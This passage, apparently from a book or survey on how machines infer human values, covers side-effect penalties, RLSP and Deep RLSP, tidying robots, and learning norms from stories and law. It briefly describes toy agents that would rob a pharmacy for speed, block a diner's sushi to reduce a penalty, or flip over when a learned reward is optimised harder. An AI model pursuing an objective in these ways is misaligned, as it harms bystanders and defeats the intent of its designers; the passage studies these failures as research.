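The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the state in which the robot started, the robot can reduce its penalty by preventing other people's changes as well as avoiding its own. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, and the penalised robot takes the dish off the belt. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot leaves the sushi alone, but it may undo its own useful work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have smashed if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna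 and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the future consequences of each action with those of doing nothing at that one moment.

One earlier measure of change depended only on whether the robot could still get back to the baseline, so it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The proposed replacement, relative reachability, measures how much less easily the robot can reach each possible state, averaged over all states. With two vases, each intact or broken, there are four possible states, and at first the robot can reach all of them. Breaking one vase makes two states permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so the penalty is 0.75.

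Even with these repairs, the penalty applies to changes that people want as well as to those they don't. Only the task reward can outweigh it, and people leave things out when they specify that reward. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that is asked for coffee and goes out to buy a cup, because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker.

The same trade-off appears in current systems. In one experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents built on language models could do favours for one another, some of which would harm an absent team. A penalty for this harm cut the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, even though it targeted only harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a later method related to relative reachability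 and adjusts the strength of the penalty while the system runs, with a guarantee on how often violations occur. This helps with choosing k, but somebody must still decide which effects should count as bad.

Shah and Krasheninnikov's argument explains why penalties on change work as well as they do. Doing nothing is often a good default because people have already put effort into the place, so most ways of changing it would make it worse. Doing nothing would be a much worse default in a flat that burglars had just ransacked. A robot that infers what the residents were trying to achieve could, in principle, leave the vase alone and still pick the drawers up off the floor.

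### Simulating the past

The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot observes a single state, s₀, and assumes that Alice acted for T steps before it. The robot also knows what each action would have done in each state, and it has a list of features that might matter to her, such as the number of broken vases. Her reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights θ.

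An impractical version would take every possible θ, simulate everything that Alice might have done if θ were her reward, and see how often the simulation ended in s₀. RLSP reaches a similar result by calculation. It uses the Boltzmann rule for her choices, in Ziebart's 2010 version, which gives a probability for every trajectory. The probability of the observed state is the sum over all the pasts that could have led to it:

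p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ).

A simpler version of the apple example shows how this works. On each of three days, Alice either picks one apple or doesn't. Let θ be the value of an apple to her minus the effort of picking it. With β = 1, she picks one with probability p = exp(θ) / (1 + exp(θ)). On the fourth morning, a robot finds two apples in a basket that it knows was empty at the start. Alice could have skipped any one of the three days, so there are three possible histories, each with probability p²(1 − p). Their total probability, 3p²(1 − p), is highest at p = 2/3, which corresponds to θ = 0.69.

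With many features the robot can't find the maximum by inspection, so RLSP starts with a guess and climbs. It needs the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights makes s₀ more probable:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(past, s₀ | θ).

The last term is the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if the robot had watched that particular past. It essentially compares what happened with what the model predicted, as Ziebart and colleagues did for taxi drivers. When chance plays a part, it also corrects for luck, because Alice chose her action before she knew how it would turn out. Since the robot did not watch any past, it averages these gradients, weighting each one by the probability of its past given s₀ and the current θ.

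In the apple example, a robot whose first guess is θ = 0 expects Alice to pick 1.5 apples on average in three days. In every past that fits, she picked two, so each past has a gradient of +0.5 and the robot raises θ. Suppose instead that the basket was as likely to have started with one apple as with none. Three more pasts then fit, in which Alice picked only one apple, and each has a gradient of −0.5. All six pasts are equally likely at θ = 0, so the average gradient is zero and the robot keeps its first guess, that an apple is worth exactly the trouble of picking it.

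The number of possible pasts grows very quickly with the number of steps. With four possible moves at each step, ten steps allow over a million sequences. RLSP avoids listing them all by working forward one step at a time and keeping running totals for each state, which combines pasts that reach the same state. It must still visit every state, which is feasible in a small grid but not in a real house. Later versions of the method replace the exact sums with neural networks.

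RLSP starts from a prior that favours small weights and returns a single best estimate of θ. This fits awkwardly with Russell's second principle, because the robot gets one reward function and no measure of how uncertain it should be. The paper also describes a sampling version, close to Ramachandran and Amir's method, that keeps a distribution over rewards. Shah and colleagues noted that a robot could use this distribution to act cautiously or to decide what to ask Alice, but they found the sampling version slower and noisier in initial experiments and did not pursue it.

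A robot that simply maximised the inferred reward would usually do nothing. RLSP assumes that Alice was working towards s₀, so s₀ is likely to get the highest score. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, his later doctoral dissertation, calls this a "status quo bias". To get any work out of the robot, the 2019 paper adds the inferred reward to the reward that Alice specified:

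θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec,

where λ sets how much her explicit instruction counts. The researchers also tried using the specified reward as the centre of the prior. The results were very similar, and the paper explains why this apparently more principled method doesn't remove the conflict. Alice probably gave the instruction because she wanted something to change, so her instruction and the room she has arranged will differ in predictable ways.

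### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, simulated environments laid out in squares. In each one, they defined a true reward and gave the robot a specified reward that usually left part of it out. They compared RLSP with three alternatives: following the specified reward alone, adding a penalty to that reward whenever the features differed from those in s₀, and using a version of Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability. In the results below, the RLSP robots knew where Alice had started.

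| Gridworld | Specified reward only | Penalty on any deviation | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full reward specified | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train left out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
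| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Any of these methods should avoid breaking the vase on the path, and only the robot with no protection against side effects breaks it. In the second world, a toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that penalises every deviation breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it was. RLSP learns only that Alice doesn't want the train broken. It gives no weight to the train's position, which changes all the time whatever she wants.

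The apples environment tests whether a robot can learn a task that nobody has given it. The specified reward is zero everywhere, and the only clue is a basket that was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. RLSP infers that apples are good in baskets and bad on trees, so the robot begins to harvest them. The two robots with penalties leave the apples on the trees. The one that penalises every deviation does nothing, because its reward in this environment can never rise above zero.

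In the fourth world, the train stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery. There were two batteries at the start and now there is one, and the train is still running. When the specified reward covers only the purple door, the penalised robots treat fetching the battery as a side effect and let the train stop. The RLSP robot delivers the battery and otherwise waits at the door. Its reason is partly wrong, because it has inferred both that Alice wants the train running and that she dislikes batteries. One used battery isn't enough evidence to tell these explanations apart. The error is harmless here, but a robot with the same reward in a house with a drawer full of spares might try to get rid of them.

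RLSP fails only on the far-away vase, which is far from Alice's route but on the robot's. None of her reasonable paths would have touched the vase, so, as in the locked attic example, the robot learns almost nothing from finding it intact, and it walks through it. The two penalties protect the vase because they don't depend on where Alice walked.

The researchers then repeated the tests without telling the robot where Alice had started, treating every starting state as equally likely. RLSP now succeeded in all five worlds, including this one. If Alice might have started at the purple door, her shortest path to the black door would have gone through the vase, so the unbroken vase became evidence that she had taken care to avoid it. The paper describes the improvement as avoiding overfitting. That is a fair description elsewhere, because knowing the starting point had led RLSP to infer that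 Alice liked carpets simply because the few possible paths crossed them. For the far-away vase, though, the extra evidence exists only because the robot doesn't know that Alice started in the corner. A robot that found this out would go back to breaking the vase. Its underlying mistake is to assume that things probably don't matter until there is evidence that they do.

### How long has she been here?

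The robot also has to assume a value for T, the number of steps Alice has been acting. If that value is too low, the robot learns too little from the room. For example, if a vase has survived for thirty days but the robot thinks Alice moved in yesterday, it assigns a probability of only 0.55 to her taking care.

If the robot overestimates T, the number of steps Alice has had to act, the effect depends on what it is trying to learn. The intact vase looks like stronger evidence that she is careful, and that conclusion is still right. But the apple estimate becomes wrong. Two apples in three days gave θ = 0.69 in the simplified example, while two apples in a hundred days give θ = −3.9, because someone who liked apples would have picked many more. With the batteries, if the robot assumes a hundred steps, the only past that fits is one in which Alice waited until the 98th step to put the battery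 in, and hardly any reward function explains that.

Shah and colleagues found that a wrong T, the assumed length of Alice's past activity, made the robot perform no worse than with the specified reward alone. They were cautious about extending this result beyond gridworlds, because people make long plans and a robot that assumes too short a past may see only part of one. RLSP also assumes that Alice had finished what she was doing by s₀, the state the robot first observes. A robot that arrived while she was repainting her kitchen could conclude that she wants the wall half-painted and the ladder in the sink.

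The tests show that a single state can contain enough information to correct a badly specified reward, but not how often it will. The researchers designed these worlds to display the method's properties and supplied the right features by hand. They also tuned λ for every method against the true reward, which a household robot would not have.

### Is the room as its occupants want it?

The argument depends on people having shaped the room to suit themselves, so an untidy room is a difficulty for it. Robin Chauhan, host of the podcast TalkRL, told Shah that when he first saw the work he was stuck on cases like dirty dishes in a dining room, or hunger and traffic accidents in the world.

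Shah replied that a robot should look at how much effort people make as well as at the result. If it could see the whole world, it would notice the lorries and cargo ships that carry food to people, and conclude that people care about having food. It might also conclude that Western countries care a great deal about feeding their own citizens and only a little about feeding anyone else. Shah granted that this was perhaps not what we wanted the robot to learn, but thought it accurately described what those countries care about, judging by their actions.

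The reply works less well for the dishes. Suppose Alice would gain 3 units of utility from a clean sink but lose 5 by washing up after a long shift, so she goes to bed. A robot that could wash up with almost no loss to anyone needs to know how much she would gain, but the dirty dishes show only that the gain was smaller than the loss. RLSP has particular trouble here because its reward depends on the state of the world and not on the action that produced it. It can allow for Alice having had something better to do, but it can represent her tiredness only if somebody has included tiredness among the features. Otherwise, the simplest explanation for a full sink is that she doesn't mind it.

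Other features of a room are outside the occupant's control. A tenant with a dark north-facing bedroom has not chosen the darkness, and the robot needs to know that she can't change which way the room faces. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in *Traces of Our Past*, a review of the psychology of such inferences, report that people make this allowance. People tend to take order as a sign that somebody has been at work, but the tendency disappears or even reverses when gravity or another natural force could have produced the order. RLSP can make the same allowance only because its designers gave it an exact model of how its world works, an assumption they call unrealistic. A robot that didn't know that limescale builds up in kettles naturally might conclude that somebody had put it there on purpose.

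People also leave objects out to tell each other something. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner mention small objects that people put down to show that a seat is taken. If someone left a coat on a chair for this reason, a robot that assumed people only arrange rooms to make them nicer would infer that the owner likes having the coat there.

RLSP assumes that one person produced the whole state, but most homes have several occupants. A thermostat may be set to 19 degrees even though nobody in the house would have chosen that temperature alone. Even working out how many people have been in a room is fairly hard. In another of Lopez-Brau and colleagues' experiments, participants saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had left them. Their judgments followed the model less closely than before, with a correlation of 0.76 across 15 rooms, and differed from it most where the evidence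 favoured one answer without settling it. A robot would also have to decide which preferences belong to whom.

An intact vase can reveal more when several people share the room, however, because each of them might have broken it. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest modelling several people who pursue different tasks but share most of their preferences about what should stay unchanged. The vase's survival would then count as evidence about all of them, though two of the flatmates may have been careful with it only because they were afraid of the third.

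The last exception comes from the 2019 paper itself. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but nobody arranged for it to. The air has stayed breathable in spite of what people do, so a method that explains the state of the world by human effort would not infer that they want it that way. Shah and colleagues thought this mattered little for household robots but might be important for more capable systems. As with the far-away vase, the cruder method of penalizing change has the advantage, because it would protect the air whether or not anyone had looked after it.

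### Alice's task and the robot's

A robot that can infer tasks may start doing them. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether they wanted this, because the robot might do a task it had inferred instead of the one Alice gave it. In the apple world, the robot had no other task to neglect. But suppose Alice has been picking apples all week, has more than she can eat, and asks the robot to water the beans. The basket of apples is evidence that she wants apples harvested, but that evidence is now out of date.

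Adding the two rewards together can't always settle such conflicts, whatever the value of λ. Suppose Alice has left books all over the floor and asks the robot to tidy up quickly. Her instruction gives a reward of 1 for each book put on the shelf, but the inferred reward subtracts 2 for moving it, because she seems to like it on the floor. The robot will tidy only if λ is more than 2. Taking a shortcut that breaks the vase adds 4 under the instruction for the time saved, but the inferred reward subtracts 6 for the breakage. The robot will avoid the vase only if λ is less than 1.5, so no value of λ gives Alice both a tidy floor and an intact vase.

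The researchers' main proposal is to split the inferred reward into two parts, one for the task Alice was doing, such as going to the black door, and one for what she wants to keep as it is, such as the vase. The robot would add only the second part to its instructions. To do this, it would have to recognise that the books on the floor are a by-product of Alice's reading, even though they look as settled as the vase in a single snapshot. Watching her tasks change over time might help, because preferences that stay the same across tasks are more likely to be the ones she wants respected.

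They also suggest that combining the rewards may be the wrong approach, and that the robot should use what it has inferred to notice conflicts and ask Alice about them. Shah's dissertation develops this idea in an assistance game, where the robot tries to maximise a reward that only Alice knows and takes its first guesses about that reward from the room. The robot would start out believing that vases should stay whole and that books may belong on the floor, and Alice could correct it about the books.

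## Does learning from the state of the world work beyond small simulated rooms?

RLSP, the algorithm that inferred Alice's preferences from the state of her room, has to visit every possible state, and a world with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced RLSP's exact sums with random samples and neural networks. They tested the new version, Deep RLSP, on bodies in a physics simulator, including the half-cheetah, a flat running figure with a front and a back leg, whose state includes the positions and speeds of its joints.

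### Sampling the past

A program can easily sample a future by starting in some state, picking an action from the policy, using the simulator to compute the next state, and repeating. Deep RLSP samples the past in much the same way, but it works backward from the observed state, s₀, using two neural networks. The inverse policy takes the current state and predicts which action led to it. The inverse dynamics model takes that action and the current state and predicts the previous state. By alternating between them, the program builds a past that is certain to end in s₀.

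The program then goes to the earliest state of each sampled past and simulates forwards, as if Alice wanted what the current reward estimate says she wants. The gradient is the difference between the two sets of feature counts:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) ≈ (average counts going backwards) − (average counts going forwards).

Suppose the vase is unbroken in the observed state, s₀, but the program's current estimate is that Alice wants it broken. The backward simulations start from s₀, so the vase is whole in them, but it gets broken in the forward simulations. The program therefore raises the reward for unbroken vases. RLSP made the same kind of comparison in the apple example, but calculated the averages exactly instead of sampling them.

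The original algorithm also needed a list of the features that might matter. A neural network trained to learn the whole reward from one observed state could simply assign 1 to that state and 0 to every other. Lindner and colleagues therefore learned the features first, without using any information about what anyone wanted. They used recordings of mostly random movement to train a network to describe each state with 30 numbers and rebuild the state from them. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers.

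The simulated pasts had to be short because small errors in the inverse dynamics model build up. The researchers began with one step and worked up to ten, and pasts of up to thirty steps gave worse results. Deep RLSP also doesn't use any information about where the past began. If Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport, a good reconstruction depends on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo. Without that information, the algorithm could in principle infer that the world has always looked like this and Alice has done nothing. That did not happen in the experiments, but the researchers warn that information about the starting point might be crucial elsewhere.

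### What the simulation was worth

For each task, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP a few states from its runs. They compared Deep RLSP with two other methods. The first ignores the past and rewards the body for resembling the average features of the observed states. The second, an imitation method called GAIL, also received the action taken in each state and the state that followed. The scores below are averages over three runs, with ten observed states.

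| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Averaged features | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, falls penalised | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |
| Hopper, falls end the run | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 813 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |

Deep RLSP reached about half the full score at running forwards, which is impressive because it was never shown the cheetah taking a step. But averaging did nearly as well on that task and far better on running backwards, probably because the state includes speeds. A cheetah in mid-run is already moving fast in the right direction, so keeping it in similar states makes it run. Almost everything in a tidy kitchen is still, so its state offers no such clue.

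The hopper, a one-legged jumper, appears twice because the researchers scored the same policies in two ways. Under one, a fall ended the run. Deep RLSP's hopper jumped but often fell, and the imitation policies scored better by standing still or falling over slowly.

The pendulum result, which seems to be the clearest win for simulating the past over averaging, depends on one run out of three. The mean score of 335 has a standard error of 333, and the top score is 1,000, so one run balanced the pendulum almost perfectly and the other two failed almost at once. A variant that used some information about the starting state scored 667 with ten observed states and 5 with fifty. The researchers also included recordings of a balanced pendulum in the training data, because a randomly pushed one falls too soon for the inverse model to learn what balance looks like.

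Better evidence comes from skills that nobody had written a reward for. In one, the cheetah moves slowly forward while balancing on its front leg. Deep RLSP learned to do this fairly well from a single state, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. The policies from averaging looked nothing like the original. Jumping was harder to learn, probably because a cheetah in mid-air could be performing many different jumps. Deep RLSP learned only erratic hops from one state and needed fifty states to match the original closely. The researchers judged these results by watching videos, since their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

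Deep RLSP also matched RLSP's behaviour in the five gridworlds, while averaging failed in several of them. In the battery world, averaging led to the conclusion that batteries should not be used up, because one was still there. Simulating the past seems worthwhile when a state can be understood only from how it came about, but it mostly adds noise when the state already looks like the goal.

More worryingly, the appendix reports that when the researchers trained a policy to maximise the reward learned from the balancing skill more thoroughly, the cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. The reward had produced good behaviour only while the optimisation was weak. This is Russell's objection to fixed objectives, applied to an objective that a machine had learned. Deep RLSP, like the main version of RLSP, also returns only a single estimate of the reward.

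### How people read traces

People make inferences of this kind without a physics simulator. In the cookie-crumb experiments by Lopez-Brau and colleagues, participants judged where someone had been going from a small pile of crumbs, and a model that reconstructed the person's path predicted their answers well. To test whether people also reconstruct the path, the researchers asked forty new participants to draw it for the same 23 rooms. The proportions of drawings that started at each door and ended at each goal correlated at 0.89 with the first group's judgments, although people drew more roundabout paths than the model did.

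People also consider what they already know about someone. In another experiment, 160 participants saw which doors or goals the same person had chosen on nine earlier visits. The model used those visits as its prior, and its predictions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.91.

However, the model does not explain well how anyone could do this quickly. It simulates walks from a door to a goal and discards those that miss the crumbs, which is most of them. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that it needed over 300,000 simulated walks per goal in a room of 49 squares. They borrowed a solution from computer graphics. Most of the light from a lamp never reaches the camera, so graphics programs trace rays from the camera back to the lamps. Similarly, they traced paths backwards from the person's observed position, favouring more probable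 previous steps and correcting for that preference afterwards. Ten paths per goal then gave comparable results.

The experiments tested the model on three kinds of puzzle, with 200 participants for each. In the first, a figure is walking towards one of three gems. In the second, locked doors block the way to the gems, so a figure standing beside a green key may want the blue gem behind the green door. In the third, a fire alarm has interrupted someone spelling a word with six letter blocks, and the task is to work out the word and which blocks the person had touched. The model's answers correlated strongly with people's in all three. With ten samples, the older method almost never found a sequence of events that could have led to the arrangement of the blocks, and even with 1,000 it sometimes found none.

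The blocks are interesting because the job is unfinished. RLSP assumes that the robot observes the world after Alice has finished, so the robot might conclude that she wants a half-painted kitchen wall. The method from Chandra and colleagues allows the snapshot to come at any point during the task, and it doesn't require knowing how long the person has been acting. A robot using it could recognise the wall as a job in progress, as long as "paint the whole wall" was on its list of possible goals. But the method only chooses between goals on that list, and doesn't estimate how much Alice cares about the vase she walks round on her way to the paint.

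It can also take into account what a person knows. In one demonstration, a hungry student has walked round a wall, found a Lebanese food truck, and is heading back towards a Korean one. The model infers that the student's favourite is Mexican food, which neither truck sells. Young children make similar inferences. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe research in which children looked at pictures of a dresser with some drawers left open and inferred whether whoever opened them had known where to find something. RLSP doesn't model searching, so from the same dresser it might infer that the owner likes open drawers.

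The correlations in these studies measure how closely a model agrees with people, not how accurate it is. Nobody had walked through the rooms in the crumb diagrams, so there was no true goal to check the answers against. People can also agree with each other and be wrong, as they may be when they judge someone's character from a messy desk.

### Putting the mugs away

Research on tidying robots has a firmer test, because a person chose where each object should go. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people online to arrange household objects in places such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. The study covered 93 kinds of object and 15 environments, and each person arranged six sets of objects in one environment. The researchers then removed some objects from an arrangement and had a program try to put them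 back where that person had put them. The program could use what remained in that arrangement and the same person's five other arrangements. The test used no physical robot, and the program worked with text labels such as "top-right shelf".

ContextSortLM uses a language model to write rules for each earlier arrangement and merge them into one list, which can include several acceptable places for an object. The model then places the remaining objects using this list and the current contents of the shelves.

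| Method | Evidence used | Objects placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Five earlier arrangements and the current one | 59% |
| APRICOT, without its usual questions to the user | Five earlier arrangements and the current one | 53% |
| TidyBot | One earlier arrangement, chosen at random | 44% |
| ConSOR | The current arrangement only | 37% |

Of the four methods, ConSOR is the closest to a robot that has just entered a stranger's house, and it did worst. Its accuracy fell to 31% in a kind of environment that wasn't in its training data. Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that robots should combine both sources of evidence, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of either. Unlike ConSOR, the top three methods all use GPT-4, which brings a good deal of common sense about where people keep things. TidyBot also had one earlier arrangement to work from,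 while the top two methods had five. On crowded shelves ConSOR and TidyBot made similar numbers of errors, so a well-filled cupboard may be about as informative as one earlier look at it. The GPT-4 version used dates from June 2023, and a current model might well score higher.

Exact matches may also be too strict a standard. The participants were less consistent than the made-up users in earlier datasets, and someone who keeps peanut butter on one shelf today may accept it on another tomorrow. The researchers asked 108 raters to study a person's earlier arrangements and judge the programs' placements. The raters tolerated most variations, but objected when items that didn't belong were put in places with a special purpose, such as a fridge's vegetable drawer. In environments with several types of surface, 61% of raters thought ContextSortLM had matched the person's preferences perfectly,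 against 7% for APRICOT. On a single column of identical shelves, APRICOT was slightly ahead. But the raters didn't know the participants either, and some wrote that the person's preferences were unclear.

These programs predict where an object would go from where similar objects are, which is closer to copying than to inferring a reward. None of them reconstructs what the person did or why. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons by having 63 people arrange objects in a simulated kitchen and living room and then fill in a questionnaire about how they had decided. The answers fitted four considerations: whether an object suits the space, whether it is within easy reach for daily routines, whether it belongs with the things around it, and whether other people would expect to find it there.

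People's layouts had little in common, with an average overlap between two participants of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no shared placements) to 1 (identical layouts). With ten objects to place, this means two people agreed on about four. Kitchens overlapped more than living rooms (0.33 against 0.22), probably because it is more obvious where cutlery belongs than where a magazine does.

Fashae and colleagues then built a planner that scores layouts on the four considerations, weighted by one person's questionnaire answers, and searches for the best total. They tested it on four participants with different priorities. It put nine and eight of ten objects where the two kitchen participants had put them, and matched the two living-room participants on six and four of ten. Two random participants would agree on about five objects in the kitchen and fewer than four in the living room, so the planner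 did better than copying a random participant's layout, though only barely in one living room. Both living-room plans put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl. The study didn't compare the planner with any other and tested only four people, so we can't tell how much the personal weights helped.

Those weights came from asking people, and a robot probably couldn't have recovered them from the layouts alone. A mug might be beside the kettle because it is within easy reach there or because it belongs with the kettle. Some placements had reasons that a robot would be unlikely to guess. One participant put many of the objects on the living-room coffee table because this person wouldn't keep them in a living room at all.

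### Which assumptions have gone

The 2019 algorithm relied on an exact model of how its world works. Deep RLSP learns to work backwards in time but still needs an accurate simulator to work forwards. When Lindner and colleagues tried to learn the forward model too, the policies worked inside the learned model but failed in the actual environment. The tidying programs avoid this problem because they don't simulate anything, but as a result they cannot distinguish what somebody arranged on purpose from what just happened.

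Researchers have made more progress on reducing the need for hand-made features. Deep RLSP learned its own features for moving bodies, but it still used the hand-made list in the gridworlds, where a door that matters is represented like any other location. Language models now supply much of what designers once had to list, such as the fact that a mug resembles a cup. But knowing that two objects are alike isn't enough to tell which differences between them matter to their owner.

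The assumption of a single occupant has changed least. Deep RLSP keeps it, and Lindner and colleagues expected shared environments to need new algorithms, because people constrain one another's actions. Each arrangement in the two tidying studies was one person's work. Chandra and colleagues did demonstrate their method on four snapshots of a museum with a guard and a thief. In one snapshot it identified both who was who and where the exit was, in two it identified only the exit, and in the last it left both uncertain. The method was also given the information that there were two people with opposite aims, and households are rarely that simple. One of Fashae and colleagues' participants mentioned a toddler when explaining why the kitchen island was clear, but a robot that assumed one occupant might infer that this person just likes empty surfaces.

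## What can a machine learn about values from texts, laws and digital records?

Fashae and colleagues knew that a toddler was the reason for the bare kitchen island only because the participant told them. People have written down such explanations for thousands of years, along with what they did, what they thought of one another and what they would not allow.

Russell counts this written record as evidence about preferences. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an interview about his book, he said machines could learn about people from novels, as we do, because novels show characters making choices and sometimes explain why. He imagined a machine that builds a general prior from books and then refines it for each person it meets, such as when it learns that someone is a vegan who voted for Donald Trump.

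This fits his third principle, because writing is something people do. But a text is harder to interpret than a vase. It is evidence about its writer and, less directly, about the people it describes, who may want very different things from the writer.

### Conduct, blame and rules

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a man drove through a village at 60 miles an hour. This report of conduct suggests that he cared more about getting home quickly than about the risk. The next week a resident writes to the paper calling him a menace, which is an expression of blame. The sign at the edge of the village sets a limit of 30, which is a rule.

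All of this is evidence about how much people there value safety, but a machine can't treat it all alike. The driver's conduct shows a trade-off he actually made. Blaming others takes little effort, and the angry resident may do 45 on the same road. The speed limit shows what somebody with authority decided, perhaps forty years ago, before the village had a school.

How often something appears in writing is a poor guide to whether people approve of it. Crime novels often describe poisonings, and a machine that took frequency for approval would conclude that people want others to be poisoned. The novels' sales show only that people enjoy reading about murder. The disapproval shows in how the characters behave. The murderer hides the poison, the detective searches for it, and the book ends with an arrest.

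Truthful reports also over-represent unusual conduct, because few people write about an ordinary day. Suppose that one shop visit in 10,000 ends in theft and the rest end with the customer paying. If people write about half of the thefts but only one in 100,000 of the ordinary visits, thefts appear in writing about five times as often as payments. A machine could correct for this if it had the reporting rates, but nobody knows them.

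### Paying for the medicine

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, avoided much of this problem by choosing which stories to use. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) illustrates their system, Quixote, with a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. If only speed counts, the robot should rob the pharmacy. In the stories people tell about collecting a prescription, the customer generally waits in line and pays.

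Quixote starts with short accounts of the same event written by many people. An earlier system, Scheherazade, merges the accounts into a plot graph, which records what events can happen, which must come before others, and which never occur in the same story. Merging helps because individual writers skip steps or put them in an odd order. Quixote then expands the graph into a tree of every story it allows, and rewards the agent whenever its actions continue one of those stories.

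Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tested the later steps in a small simulated town with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home either strong drugs, which need a prescription, or weak ones, which don't. It could buy or steal the drugs, and stealing took fewer steps. The plot graph allowed 213 stories. Each new event in a story earned 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that included it, so an event in half of them was worth 5. Everything else scored −1.

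After 200,000 practice runs, the agent never stole anything. It went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. Each medical examination had a 25% chance of failing. If the first one failed, the agent tried the doctor's office. If both failed, which should happen one time in sixteen, it bought the weak drugs.

For this test, though, Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph by hand. The result therefore shows that a plot graph can keep an agent from stealing, but not that crowd-written stories can supply a good plot graph. The agent also didn't learn to avoid theft in general, since stealing earned the same reward of −1 as a step to the left. It paid for the medicine because the plot graph included paying. In a situation the stories didn't cover, such as finding the medicine on an unattended counter, it would have no reason to leave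 the money.

The scoring also treats frequency as a measure of importance, which was the mistake with the crime novel. This works here because the stories describe an ordinary errand. If they were about getting away with murder, the agent would learn to hide the bottle. Riedl called the technique "a primitive first step" towards moral reasoning, best suited to robots with a limited purpose.

Later work used stories that come with a judgement attached. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) takes its data from *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running feature in an American children's magazine. Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well, so approval and blame do not have to be inferred from the plot. *Story Shaping* (2023) rewards an agent for how it completes a task as well as for completing it, and reports that this visibly changed the agent's behaviour without making it worse at the task.

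### Law as a record of settled arguments

Stories leave open whose judgement should count when people disagree. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, proposes that machines learn society's values from law, because a public procedure has already settled such disagreements. He is concerned mainly with law as information for AI systems to use, rather than as a means of punishing machines or their makers.

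Nay starts from the problem Russell sees in fixed objectives. Legislators and people who sign contracts face it too, because they can't foresee every situation, and lawyers have spent centuries developing ways to fill the gaps. One is fiduciary duty, which requires an investment adviser, for example, to act in the client's interests even in situations their contract doesn't mention. Nay suggests training AI systems on records of how fiduciaries have behaved, and holding more capable systems to stricter duties.

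A machine that is loyal to its user may still harm other people, so it also needs a source of values for society at large. Nay proposes using law, because courts can settle what it means and legislatures can change it. He rejects surveys and crowd judgements because they have no authority and soon go out of date, and philosophical theories because philosophers disagree and have no procedure for settling their disagreements or updating their answers. He also argues that statutes are better evidence of public attitudes than polls, since legislators who misjudge those attitudes can lose their seats. The machine would learn values from statutes, and learn from court decisions how to apply them to particular cases.

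Nay also argues that companies have a reason to build machines that understand the law, even at some cost, because they already want to avoid fines and prison sentences. They have much less reason to build machines that are good in ways nobody enforces.

One objection is that law sets only a minimum standard. It is legal, for example, to forget your mother's birthday or let down a friend who is moving house. Nay accepts that law doesn't cover many things people value, and would let users choose an ethical framework for those. The machine would use public law mainly to learn what it must not do. This seems a reasonable answer, but it means that law can supply only part of what Russell's machine needs to know. Even if the machine learned all of the law, it would still need to learn everyday preferences, such as what someone likes to eat.

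Law can also be unjust. In 1955, a machine that learned its values from the laws of Montgomery, Alabama, would have told Rosa Parks to give up her seat on the bus. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has held political power, and replies that citizens can change it, a power that would matter even more if machines learned from law. But officials kept most of Montgomery's black residents from voting, so those laws hardly recorded what the people living under them had agreed to. Parks also helped to change the law by breaking it, and a machine that treated the law as settled values would have counted her protest as an error.

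Statutes also don't track attitudes as closely as the argument requires. Nay gives the example of a legislature banning discrimination against LGBT workers, thereby showing that the public opposes it. But the US Congress had passed no such ban by 2020, when the Supreme Court ruled that a 1964 statute already contained one. A machine that used either year to date the change in American attitudes would have been badly wrong. Nay leaves open how much weight each law should get as evidence of what people think.

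Laws also differ by country. Selling cannabis is a licensed business in Toronto and a very serious crime in Singapore. A machine could follow local law, as a careful traveller does, but travellers don't usually treat a country's laws as a guide to what its people value. Nay's argument depends on democratic consent, so it gives no reason to adopt an unelected government's laws.

### What predicting the next word teaches

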